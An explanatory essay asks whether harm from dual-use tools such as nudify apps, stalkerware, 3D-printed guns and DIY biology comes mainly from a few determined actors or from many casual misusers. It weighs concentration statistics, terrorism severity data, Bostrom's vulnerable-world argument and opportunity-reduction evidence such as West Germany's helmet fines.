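# Are harms from dual-use tools driven by rare determined actors or by widespread casual misuse?

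## The question and how to measure who causes harm

A dual-use tool is a tool or technique with ordinary, legitimate uses that people can also use to harm others. Kitchen knives qualify, but the term usually refers to newer technology, such as image generators, phone-monitoring software, 3D printers, laboratory methods, and general-purpose AI systems like chatbots. Once such a tool is cheap and easy to get, some people misuse it, and there is long-running disagreement about who causes the harm. Some people think a few determined individuals cause most of it. Others blame a large number of people who would never seek out a weapon but will use one that is readily available. There is also a case for blaming the few businesses and hobbyists who equip everyone else. The answer matters for policy because a small obstacle, such as an extra login step, may deter someone acting out of boredom but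 will hardly slow someone prepared to spend six months on the task.

Four technologies have produced enough experience to test these views, alongside AI itself.

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person who did not consent to it. Many are made with nudify tools, which are apps, sites or bots that turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found dozens of such cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive of harms involving AI. The victims were overwhelmingly women and girls, and cases surged as nudify apps became easier to find.

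Stalkerware is commercial software that secretly monitors another person's phone, including messages, calls and location. Vendors often market it for monitoring children or employees. Often a partner or former partner installs it after getting hold of the phone for a few minutes.

3D-printed guns are firearms with some or all parts made on a 3D printer, a machine that builds objects in thin layers, usually of plastic. Designs have circulated online since 2013, when the American group Defense Distributed released files for a single-shot plastic pistol. Many later designs combine a printed frame with metal parts.

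Amateurs practise DIY biology outside professional institutions, in garages, kitchens and community laboratories. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), a critical review of common beliefs about the field, describes how early forecasts of home molecular laboratories grew into a fear that the hobby would supply bioterrorists with knowledge and equipment. The hobbyists have a code of ethics, according to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018).

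### Four kinds of people

A *casual misuser* misuses a tool because it is at hand, with little planning or effort, and often only once. A *determined actor* wants a harmful result enough to spend time and money and take risks to achieve it, and looks for another way when the first is blocked.

A *repeat misuser* is anyone with two or more recorded acts of misuse, whatever the motive. This category overlaps with the other two. A teenager who uses a free app to make thirty fake nudes of classmates over a school year is a repeat misuser but may still be a casual one. Someone who spends two years preparing a single attack is a determined actor but not a repeat misuser. Most datasets record the number of acts but not the motive, so people often use repetition as a proxy for determination and draw wrong conclusions.

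A *supplier* is a person or business that builds, adapts, sells or hosts the means by which others do harm. Hoffmann's report distinguishes "harm by design", where the developer of a system intends the harm, from "misuse", where only the user does. Someone who coaxes a general image generator into producing a fake nude is misusing it, while a nudify app is harm by design, even if it runs on the same model. Suppliers often take a dual-use tool and narrow it to the harmful use. Hoffmann adds that outsiders usually cannot see which model a system runs on, so the line is often hard to draw.

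### Breaking total harm into factors

Over any given period, the total harm from a tool is a product of four numbers:

total harm = people with access × share who misuse × acts per misuser × harm per act

The competing views emphasize different terms. If casual misuse dominates, the terms that matter most are the number of users and the share who misuse the tool, because a small share of a huge user base is still a lot of people. Determined actors matter through the number of acts each commits and, above all, the harm per act. Suppliers affect several terms at once. An effective nudify site widens access, tempts people who would not otherwise have bothered, and makes the tenth image as easy to produce as the first.

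*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers by attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. This version merges the first two factors above because it counts only people who already attack, and it adds a separate term for the chance of success. That term hardly matters for nudify tools, since nearly every attempt works, but it matters a great deal for homemade guns and pathogens. In those cases, "harm per act" must be an average that includes failed attempts.

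When nine security experts estimated how AI would change these terms for one type of attack, they disagreed much more about the quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about the probabilities, partly because a probability cannot go above 1. Still, the dispute over casual and determined misuse depends on the number of attackers, which is among the hardest things for experts to estimate.

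The last factor in the formula must be an average over acts, so that a person with fifty acts counts fifty times. If the most active people also commit the most harmful acts, averaging over people instead makes both this factor and the total too low.

### An invented population

Suppose 10,000 people have access to some tool and 1,000 of them misuse it in a year.

| Group | People | Acts each | Total acts | Share of misusers | Share of acts |
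|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time misusers | 800 | 1 | 800 | 80% | 20% |
| Occasional repeaters | 150 | 6 | 900 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Heavy repeaters | 50 | 46 | 2,300 | 5% | 57.5% |
| All misusers | 1,000 | 4 (average) | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |

In this population, most misusers act once, but the 200 repeat misusers, a minority, account for 3,200 of the 4,000 acts. People who cite one of these facts to rebut the other are not disagreeing, because both are true.

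The average of four acts per misuser is correct, but it matches no one in the table and is a poor guide to what would help. A warning message that stopped half of the one-time misusers would prevent 400 acts, a tenth of the total. Removing the 50 heavy repeaters would prevent 2,300 acts if no one took their place.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Measuring who causes harm requires both prevalence, the share of a population that has misused a tool at least once, and concentration, the share of all acts of misuse, or of all harm, that comes from the most active few. Criminologists measure concentration with methods borrowed from the study of income.

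To draw a Lorenz curve, rank people from most to least active, then plot the cumulative share of acts against the cumulative share of people. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, illustrate it with 100 imaginary crimes in ten places. The worst place has 22 crimes, the next 18 and the next 17, so the curve passes through 22% of crimes at 10% of places, 40% at 20%, and 57% at 30%. If every place had ten crimes, the curve would be a straight diagonal. (Economists usually rank from the bottom up, which flips the curve below the diagonal and changes nothing else.)

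The Gini coefficient summarizes the curve as one number, the area between the curve and the diagonal divided by the whole area on that side of the diagonal. It ranges from 0, where all contribute equally, to 1, where one contributes everything. It is 0.39 in Bernasco and Steenbeek's example and about 0.68 for the 1,000 misusers in the table.

That last figure depends on leaving out the 9,000 people who never misused the tool. Put them back in and the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.97, though nobody's behaviour has changed. The headline percentages move in the same way. The repeat misusers behind 80% of the acts are 20% of misusers and 2% of users. If p is the share of users who misuse the tool, the two coefficients obey a simple rule:

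Gini (all users) = 1 − p × (1 − Gini (misusers only))

When misuse is rare, the all-users figure is close to 1 no matter how evenly the acts are spread among misusers. For example, if 1% of users each misuse a tool exactly once, the figure is 0.99.

The choice of denominator often affects how concentrated harm appears in real studies. *Ravenous wolves revisited* (Martinez, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a review of 73 studies of how crime is distributed among offenders, recounts the best-known case, a cohort of boys from Philadelphia. A small group of them accounted for about 52% of all police contacts. That group was 6% of the whole cohort but 18% of the boys with any police contact, so police contacts look more concentrated when the whole cohort is the denominator.

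Rare events can also look concentrated through chance alone. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) gives the example of New York, which has about 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year. Even if no two homicides happened on the same segment, 0.25% of segments would contain all of them. Counting only segments with at least one crime reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, because some segments will still have more than one crime by chance. The paper's solution is to distribute the crimes at random and compare the real concentration with the result. By this test, the invented population is much more concentrated than chance would produce. If its 4,000 acts were scattered at random over 10,000 users, roughly 3,300 people would have at least one, instead of 1,000, and nobody would have anywhere near 46.

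### Heavy tails and the Pareto rule

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the proportion of cases larger than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible value. The smaller the exponent a, the more of the total comes from the largest values.

The share of the total that belongs to the top fraction q follows in two steps. Cases above x make up a fraction q = (m/x)^a of all cases. Provided a is greater than 1, they hold a share (m/x)^(a−1) of the total. Eliminating x gives

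share held by the top fraction q = q^(1−1/a)

Take the top fifth, q = 0.2. With a = 1.16 the exponent is about 0.14, and 0.2^0.14 is about 0.80, which is the familiar 80/20 rule. With a = 2 the exponent is one half and the top fifth holds about 45%. The gap widens further up. The top 1% holds about 53% of the total in the first case and 10% in the second. "A few account for most of it" is therefore a claim about the exponent, and *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) makes the point that 80/20 holds exactly at only one value. (Physicists often quote the exponent as a + 1, so the same distribution appears there with 2.16.)

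Averages are unreliable for this kind of data. Newman shows in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the distribution has no finite mean when a is 1 or less. Any actual set of records still has an average, but the next record can change it sharply, and it is not a reliable guide to the next set. Newman's estimate for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths relative to population, corresponds to a = 0.8. Even when a is 1.16 and the mean is finite, the worst case keeps growing with the length of the record. Ten times as many cases should make the maximum roughly seven times as large, so a decade without a major case is weak evidence that the worst is small.

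Newman also warns that not every skewed distribution is a power law. The sizes of people's email address books, for example, span about three orders of magnitude but fit a different curve. Most real data follow a power law only above some minimum value, if at all. A skewed histogram of misuse is therefore not enough to show that misuse follows a power law.

Both acts per person and harm per act can have heavy tails, and the two are largely unrelated. Acts per person usually has some ceiling because even a very dedicated harasser has limited time, though automation raises it. Harm per act may have no ceiling that anyone has yet observed, as with the severity of terrorist attacks. If every act in the earlier invented population does one unit of harm, except that one of the 800 one-time misusers does 10,000 units in a single act, that person is responsible for 71% of all harm. The repeat misusers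 still commit 80% of the acts, so a Lorenz curve of acts is unchanged, but their share of the harm drops to 23%.

### Where the data mislead

Surveys are the usual way to estimate prevalence, but when a behaviour is rare, false positives can distort the estimate more than people hiding what they have done. Scientific American's *When Small Numbers Lead to Big Errors* gives an example from the Harvard researcher David Hemenway about Americans who use a gun in self-defence. Reasonable studies put the true figure near 0.1% of the population a year. If 1% of respondents answer wrongly, through confusion, bad memory or mischief, a survey of 10,000 people finds about 110 cases when there are really 10. Errors like this make misuse look more widespread than it is, which favours the casual-misuse view.

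Police files, platform logs and incident databases have a different weakness in that they contain only detected cases. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, points out that the analysis will be biased if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones. They probably do, since a careful, determined actor leaves less evidence than a careless teenager. The AI Incident Database relies on journalism, and Hoffmann notes that it over-represents incidents that attract attention.

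Records of misuse give a distorted picture even when every act is equally likely to be detected. Suppose each act in the invented population has a 5% chance of detection. About 125 of the 1,000 misusers will then appear in the records. Only 40 of them, or 32%, will be one-time misusers, compared with 80% of all misusers, because people who act more often are more likely to be detected at least once. Someone who acts 46 times has a 91% chance. Yet 86 of the 125 will have only one entry, and more than half of those 86 will be repeat misusers. A researcher who treats the people on file as typical will overestimate how active a typical misuser is, while one who assumes that a single entry means a single act will underestimate how many people on file are repeat misusers. Counting accounts instead of people adds another error, since one person with five accounts looks like five people.

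Short records also undercount repetition. Farrell, Sousa and Weisel's *The Time-Window Effect in the Measurement of Repeat Victimization* used three years of police data on home burglaries in Baltimore, Dallas and San Diego to count repeats at the same address over windows of different lengths. A one-month window captured 33% to 38% as many repeats as a one-year window. One year captured 42% more than six months, three years captured 57% more than one, and the count was still rising at the end of the data. The exact figures will not carry over to people who misuse software, because the study measured burglaries of homes and some of the addresses were whole apartment blocks. But a month of logs from a nudify site would likewise make many of its regular users look like people who tried it once.

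## The case that rare determined actors cause most harm

Criminologists find that a small share of offenders commits much of recorded crime, and terrorism researchers find that a few attacks cause a large share of the deaths. People who blame a determined minority for most harm cite these findings and predict that a dangerous tool available to everyone will eventually reach someone who wants mass casualties. But the most frequent offenders and the deadliest attackers are different groups, and a repeat offender is not necessarily a determined actor.

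### Concentration among offenders

The best-known evidence is *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), in which the criminologists Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin used school, police and military draft records to trace 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to their eighteenth birthday. Roughly 65% of the boys had no recorded offence, 16.2% had one, 12.4% had two to four, and 6.3% had five or more, according to *Prevalence of Delinquency* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1990). The boys with five or more, known as chronic offenders, accounted for about half of all police contacts.

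The pattern was a little stronger in the next generation. *Chronic Juvenile Offender* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1990) compared the first cohort with 13,160 boys born in the city in 1958. In the later cohort, 7.5% were arrested at least five times, and they committed 61% of the offences.

Other studies also find that a small share of offenders commits a large share of crimes, though the concentration is weaker than in the famous studies. The review that recounts the Philadelphia case covered 73 studies and pooled results from those with enough data. It found that the most active 10% of offenders committed about 41% of crimes, and the most active 20% about 58%. The 80/20 rule fit only when the review counted whole populations, including people who had never offended.

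Sweden's national registers allow the same analysis for a whole country. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 %*, followed 2,393,765 people born between 1958 and 1980 and counted their convictions for non-sexual violent crime from 1973 to 2004. Only 3.9% had any such conviction. The last two columns of the table come from dividing the paper's totals. "Aggravated" here means murder, manslaughter, aggravated assault or aggravated robbery.

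| Violent convictions per person | People | Share of population | Share of all violent convictions | Aggravated, as share of the group's violent convictions | Convictions for other crimes, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% | 65% | 5 |
| 3–10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% | 57% | 18 |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% | 50% | 51 |

The 24,342 people in the bottom two rows are the 1% in the title, and they had 63.2% of the convictions. The risk of another conviction rose with each one. Of people with one violent conviction, 44% got a second. Of those with three, 68% got a fourth, and after eleven, about 90% got another.

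These numbers are strong evidence of concentration, but they don't show that the most active people commit the worst acts. Aggravated crimes make up a smaller share of convictions among the most persistent offenders than among people with one or two convictions. Falk and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a serious first crime brings a long sentence, which leaves less time to commit others, but they had no data on sentences.

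They also calculate that 53% of violent convictions would disappear if everyone stopped after a third, but their own counts give 32%. The 24,342 people would still have had three convictions each, or 73,026 in all, which leaves 75,142 to prevent. The 53% appears to include the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth. The difference matters for any policy that acts only after a record of misuse, because a good part of the harm has already happened by then.

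Online behaviour can look far more concentrated than violent crime. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered US voters with Twitter accounts from August to November 2020. It counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that poses as a news outlet but lacks the editorial standards of one. It defined supersharers as the most prolific sharers, who together posted 80% of these links, and found only 2,107 of them, or 0.3% of the panel.

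Supersharers also had more influence than most users. About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of them, and they supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Unlike in the Swedish data, the most active people also seem to have had more effect per act.

Two comparisons make the 0.3% less striking. Another 10,464 people posted at least three fake-news links, so supersharers were about 17% of everyone who posted that many. That is close to the 18% of Philadelphia offenders who were chronic, although supersharers accounted for a larger share of the fake news than chronic offenders did of the offenses. Legitimate political news was also concentrated, with 1.7% of the panel posting 80% of it. *Compared to what?* (Eck, Lee and colleagues, 2017) observes that many physical, biological and social phenomena are concentrated, and that concentrated crime may come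 from the same ordinary processes. Heavy Twitter use probably explains some, but not all, of the supersharers' dominance, since fake news was more concentrated than legitimate political news.

It is also unclear whether supersharers are determined. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate that at most 7.1% of them were bots, though earlier researchers had suspected automation. Three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently done by hand. The team doesn't know whether the motive was activism, a wish to mislead, or neither. Supersharers posted an average of 2.8 fake-news links a day, which someone could do out of habit, with no plan and very little effort.

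### Who the records leave out

Arrest and conviction records cover only people who get caught. Moffitt (1993) points out that antisocial behaviour begins long before it first appears in police data, and surveys find much more of it. CYC-Net, a website for people who work with children, summarizes long-running studies in which 85% of boys and 77% of girls in Denver, and 88% of boys in Pittsburgh, reported some physical aggression before the age of 13. By comparison, only 35% of the Philadelphia boys ever had a recorded offence. Much of the childhood aggression was presumably minor and hardly comparable to armed robbery, but the casual-misuse view is about minor acts by many people.

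Falk and colleagues reply that different sources on violence give different base rates but similar associations between violence and its predictors. That defends their findings about risk factors better than it defends the 63%, which depends on who commits the unrecorded acts. About 62,000 extra acts by everyone else would bring the persistent group's share down to half. That is one act for every 38 people in the rest of the cohort, which does not seem like much over three decades. But persistent offenders have unrecorded acts too, and four or five each would restore the original percentage. General surveys can't settle who commits the unrecorded acts, because they tend to miss the most active offenders.

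Another problem is that persistent offenders rarely specialize. The Swedes with eleven or more violent convictions averaged another 51 convictions for other crimes. In this group, 93% had been convicted of theft, 87% of a traffic violation such as drunk driving, and 68% of a drug offence. About 60% had been diagnosed in hospital with a substance use disorder. This looks more like impulsiveness than long preparation. It also suggests that a new tool might add little to the harm these people do, since they already use whatever is available.

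Defenders of the determined-actor view can accept this and still argue that the tool matters, because it affects how much damage the same person can do. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) reports that terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least one person caused an average of 2.4 casualties with knives, 4.1 with firearms and 18.9 with explosives. These figures give the argument some support, although some of the gap must reflect the attackers, since well-organized groups are more likely to build bombs. Clauset and colleagues expect attackers who lose access to one weapon to switch to others that are harder to restrict. But someone who has to switch from explosives to a knife will usually hurt fewer people.

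### The heavy tail of terrorist attacks

The main purpose of that study was to measure how severity varies from attack to attack. Its data came from a database of terrorist incidents around the world between 1968 and 2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. The average death toll was 4.35, with a standard deviation of nearly 32, and the largest was 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001. (The database treats the attacks in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania that day as separate events.)

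Above 12 deaths, the distribution fits a power law with an exponent of 2.38. Clauset and colleagues use the physicists' convention, so the exponent a in the Pareto formula (m/x)^a is 1.38. Among the 547 attacks in this tail, the fraction that kill at least x people is about

(12/x)^1.38

An attack that kills ten times as many people is therefore about 24 times as rare (10^1.38 ≈ 24), so each tenfold step up in size still contributes about 40% (10/24) as many deaths as the step below it. If death tolls followed a bell curve, as people's heights do, the contribution would fall to almost nothing after one or two steps. Under the fitted curve, the deadliest 1% of attacks in the tail should account for about 28% of the tail's deaths, and the deadliest 10% for more than half.

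A single attack can kill as many people as hundreds of others. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, as many as about 630 average deadly attacks. It caused 7% of the deaths but was only one of 9,101 deadly attacks, so it would barely affect a count of incidents.

Clauset and colleagues argue that the attack that killed 2,749 people belongs to the same distribution as the rest, and a rough calculation supports this. According to the formula, about one in 1,800 attacks in the tail should kill at least that many people. The tail contains 547 attacks, so the expected number of that size is 0.3, which makes the event unlikely but not bizarre.

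Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested this more carefully on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, resampled the remaining data thousands of times, fitted a curve to each sample, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large over the whole period. The power law gave 30% to 35%. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19% and 11%. The data were not enough to determine which curve was right, so the earlier paper's rejection of the log-normal now looks too confident. All three estimates still support the conclusion that very large attacks are not flukes.

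Clauset, Young and Gleditsch also suggest an explanation for why the distribution might have this shape, in which determination is central. Suppose the potential severity of a plot grows exponentially with the time spent planning it, at rate g, while arrests, deaths and second thoughts end plots at a constant rate d. The chance that a plot survives to time t is e^(−dt), and its severity by then is proportional to e^(gt). Eliminating t gives a power law in which the fraction of attacks above size x is proportional to x^(−d/g). If governments have a slight advantage, d is a little larger than g, so the exponent a = d/g is slightly above 1, roughly in line with the data.

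They call this a toy model, and it leaves out nearly everything about politics, but it fits some well-known cases. Planning for the September 2001 attacks seems to have started in 1996. The London bombers of 21 July 2005, who apparently rushed to copy the attack of 7 July, failed to detonate any of their main charges.

### Whether the tail carries over to new tools

A curve fitted to four decades of bombings and shootings may be a poor guide to harms from a tool that did not exist then. Clauset and Woodard assume that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, though they accept that this can't be strictly true over long periods. Paddock (2013) introduces the published debate on their paper in *Editorial* and notes that discussants questioned whether attacks are independent and how to model extremes. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of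 large terrorist events"* (2014), a contribution to that debate, raises the broader problem of predicting rare events from history alone.

The tail may be much heavier for some weapons than for others. For deaths and injuries combined, the 2007 study estimates an exponent of 2.6 for knives, 2.4 for firearms and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons, where a lower exponent means a heavier tail. The last estimate is very weak evidence because it rests on only 19 attacks, one of which has a badly inflated casualty count.

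The general shape of the distribution has been very stable, holding for every type of weapon in the study, in rich and poor countries, and through the end of the Cold War. So a new weapon seems more likely to change the exponent than to eliminate the tail of large attacks. If it makes large attacks easier, past data will understate the danger.

This reply works for tools that can kill many people at once, but not for every dual-use tool. A sexual deepfake or a copy of stalkerware usually has one target. It can harm that person severely, but one such act has no obvious way to do thousands of times as much damage as another. For these tools, the number of acts probably matters more than the harm done by the worst one.

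If small and large terrorist attacks come from the same distribution, the people behind the largest ones may not be a distinct type. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4% to 12% chance of another attack on the scale of New York between 2012 and 2021 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and 19% to 46% if there were 2,000. On this model, reducing the number of ordinary attacks also reduces the chance of a catastrophe, even if nobody can identify the worst attackers in advance. But every attack in the database was an act of political violence that hurt someone, so the data can be used to compare more and less successful terrorists but not to show what casual misusers would do with the same weapons.

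### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

No tool that makes mass killing easy has ever been widely available, so neither criminal records nor terrorism data cover one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses a thought experiment instead. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that a bomb could be made from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and that humanity was lucky that physics made nuclear bombs hard to build.

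Bostrom argues that human motives vary so much that for almost any terrible act, a small fraction of people would choose it. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Police forces cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every individual or small group. He concludes that if a technology is both destructive and easy to use, some members of the residual will have it, and devastation becomes extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

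The force of the argument comes from large numbers. If each person with access independently has a probability p of belonging to the residual, the chance that at least one of N people does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a dual-use tool to cause mass harm. If the rate is exactly one in a million, a tool that only 10,000 specialists can use has a 1% chance of reaching at least one such person. With a million users the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is above 99.99%. The chance rises because more people have access, even if nobody becomes more violent.

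The usual remedies work badly against people like this. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die, even if capture is certain. Reducing their number helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows in advance whether it would take a thousand people to devastate civilization with a new technology, or only one. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which removes about 10% of the risk if the possibilities span three orders and about 5% if they span six. He concludes that stopping such attacks in general would require extremely effective preventive policing, and he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck.

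The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, is more hopeful about milder measures. He proposes mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie and shrinking the residual through deradicalization. A good map would help by narrowing the uncertainty that makes Bostrom so pessimistic about shrinking the residual. Halving the residual could make a real difference if a weapon needs hundreds of separate attackers, but it would achieve very little if the weapon needs only one, unless the residual were already tiny.

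Bostrom's argument doesn't always depend on determined actors. He expects the users of an easily made bomb to include extortionists, people with delusions, and some who just want to see what would happen. The last group would be casual misusers, able to take part only because the bomb takes so little effort. In a harder version, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small device. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive that, though well-resourced terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. If the same year of work produced a pathogen that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to cause that harm. Determined actors are therefore the main concern when a weapon is hard to make but extraordinarily destructive. As the weapon gets easier to make, more people might also use it on impulse.

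The argument is weakest on the size of the residual. One in a million is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the true figure were one in a billion, a tool with ten million users would have only a 1% chance of reaching anyone in the residual. Bostrom also regards it as an open question whether a technology this dangerous will ever exist. He has some evidence that the motive exists, since both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. But these were organizations with money and many members, so their ambitions are weak evidence about how many individuals would do the same alone.

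## The case that widespread casual misuse causes most harm

The case for casual misuse holds that many ordinary people will do something wrong if it is easy and nobody seems likely to stop them. On this view, a cheap and simple tool leads people to misuse it who would otherwise have done nothing, and there are enough of them to cause most of the harm. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, depends on people so rare that nobody knows how many there are.

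### Effort, risk and temptation

The idea comes from criminology. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) argue that opportunity is as much a cause of crime as upbringing or personality. They describe an offender who weighs effort, risk and reward hastily and attends mostly to his immediate surroundings. A locked door therefore deters him more than the possibility of a prison sentence.

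Felson and Clarke's simplest example is a shop that makes stealing easy. More people try it, and each thief gets away with more thefts. In the formula for total harm, the first effect raises the share of people who misuse a tool, and the second raises the number of acts per misuser. Bostrom treats the share as a more or less fixed fact about human motives, while Felson and Clarke argue that it rises as the act gets easier.

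In an American study from the 1920s, researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time.

Ticket fraud on the London Underground also fell sharply when it began to take more effort. Passengers used to cheat ticket machines by wrapping a 10p coin in silver foil so that it passed for a 50p. Any schoolchild could do it, and at the peak the machines took in nearly 95,000 of these a month. After the Underground modified the machines, fake £1 coins began to appear. Making one meant filling a copper pipe with solder and slicing it carefully. The monthly count never reached 3,500, under 4% of the earlier peak, even though each fake was worth twice as much. Most people who had been willing to wrap coins in foil were evidently unwilling to do the extra work.

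Easy access to a means of harm can matter even when the motive is strong. In 1958, 5,298 people in England and Wales killed themselves, about half of them with domestic gas, which was then poisonous. As suppliers switched to safer gas, deaths by this method fell from 2,637 to 23 by 1975, and total suicides fell by 30%. Some people probably turned to other methods, since suicides by other means rose by about 1,000. If all of that rise came from people switching methods, it offset nearly 40% of the fall in gas deaths.

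Felson and Clarke also call opportunity a "root cause" because no crime can happen without it. This argument is weak, because no crime can happen without an offender either. The important question is whether people who lose an easy opportunity give up or find another. Clarke later explained that if opportunity causes crime, reducing it should reduce crime, but if it only determines when and where people offend, they will go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement.

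### West Germany's helmet fines

West Germany's motorcycle helmet law, though unrelated to theft, provides one of the best tests of whether casual misuse causes most harm. The country required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on slower ones from July 1978, but set no penalty for riding without one until it introduced on-the-spot fines in August 1980. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, saw that the fines created a problem for people who stole motorcycles on impulse, because they would probably not have a helmet with them and riding without one now attracted attention. Thieves who planned ahead could bring a helmet.

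Thefts did not fall while the rule had no penalty, but they began to fall after fines were introduced, according to police counts that Felson and Clarke reprint.

| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Bicycles stolen | Cars stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 358,865 | 64,131 |
| 1981 | 143,317 | 410,223 | 71,916 |
| 1982 | 134,735 | 453,850 | 78,543 |
| 1983 | 118,550 | 415,398 | 82,211 |
| 1984 | 90,008 | 376,946 | 72,170 |
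| 1985 | 73,442 | 337,337 | 69,659 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 301,890 | 70,245 |

Motorcycle thefts fell by 98,945, or 65%, in six years. Mayhew and colleagues considered other explanations. The number of teenagers was shrinking, but that should have reduced other kinds of theft too, and those rose by 21%. Wider ownership could have left fewer people needing to steal a motorcycle, but this is unlikely because registrations did not increase after 1980. The gradual decline leaves some room for other causes, though Mayhew and colleagues attribute it to stricter enforcement and growing awareness of the law.

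Similar falls elsewhere make coincidence less likely. Motorcycle thefts in London dropped by 24% in the year after Britain's helmet law of 1973. In the Netherlands, the share of national survey respondents who reported a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% in 1974 to 6.4% in 1975, when its helmet law took effect. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) reports the same effect in that city.

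To test for displacement, Mayhew and colleagues looked at what a frustrated motorcycle thief would most likely steal instead. Someone who wants a joyride or a way home at night might take a car or a bicycle. He is less likely to mug someone for the taxi fare, since that means confronting a victim and risking a much heavier sentence.

Car thefts were 6,114 higher in 1986 than in 1980, an increase equal to only 6% of the fall in motorcycle thefts. Comparing just those two years slightly understates possible displacement, because car thefts peaked in between. Over all six years, thieves took about 60,000 more cars and 305,000 fewer motorcycles than if both had stayed at their 1980 levels. Even if every extra car theft was a displaced motorcycle theft, displacement would explain only about a fifth of the fall in motorcycle thefts. Car thefts also dropped sharply in 1984, the year motorcycle thefts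 fell the most, when displacement should have made them rise.

The bicycle figures are harder to interpret. In 1982 thieves took 95,000 more bicycles than in 1980 but only 18,000 fewer motorcycles, so most of the increase must have had a cause other than thieves switching from motorcycles. Later, a change in insurance and better locks may have lowered the figures. Swings this large could easily hide some displacement to bicycles.

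Mayhew and colleagues infer that perhaps most of the thefts had been for joyriding or a ride home, because people stealing motorcycles to sell or keep would have brought a helmet. But they interviewed no thieves, and police counted thefts rather than the people committing them, so tens of thousands of people may each have given up one theft, or a much smaller group may each have given up many. The study is good evidence that a minor obstacle stops a lot of crime, but weaker evidence that many different people were committing it.

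The result also doesn't guarantee that every obstacle will work. Felson and Clarke cite a Dutch review of 55 displacement studies, in which 22 found no displacement and 33 found some, though never enough to cancel the benefit. But when British manufacturers fitted steering locks to new cars from 1971, thieves turned to older cars, which were just as useful and easy to find. Mayhew and colleagues expect displacement when another offence serves a similar purpose without much more risk or effort. Blocking one nudify app when a search turns up ten others looks more like the case of the steering locks than that of the helmets.

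### Misusers who do not think they did anything wrong

Even when misusing a tool is easy, most people need to feel that it is acceptable. Those who blame casual misuse argue that ordinary people justify it by persuading themselves that nobody really gets hurt.

*Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes…* (Marns and Hollett, 2026) tested this on 213 heterosexual men from an Australian university and the surrounding community. The study measured four "dark" personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) and acceptance of rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse sexual assault or blame its victims. The men then read fictional scenarios and said how likely they would be to make a sexual deepfake.

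Men who minimised or excused harm were more willing to make deepfake pornography. Blaming victims did not predict willingness. Dark personality traits had small correlations with willingness, but Marns and Hollett found that these were no longer significant after they controlled for age and education. The men were also more willing to target a celebrity than someone they knew. Marns suggests, in Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, that social distance makes the harm seem smaller.

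The finding about personality is uncertain. A sample of 213 can easily miss a modest effect, and *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy…* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2021) found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to make and share such images.

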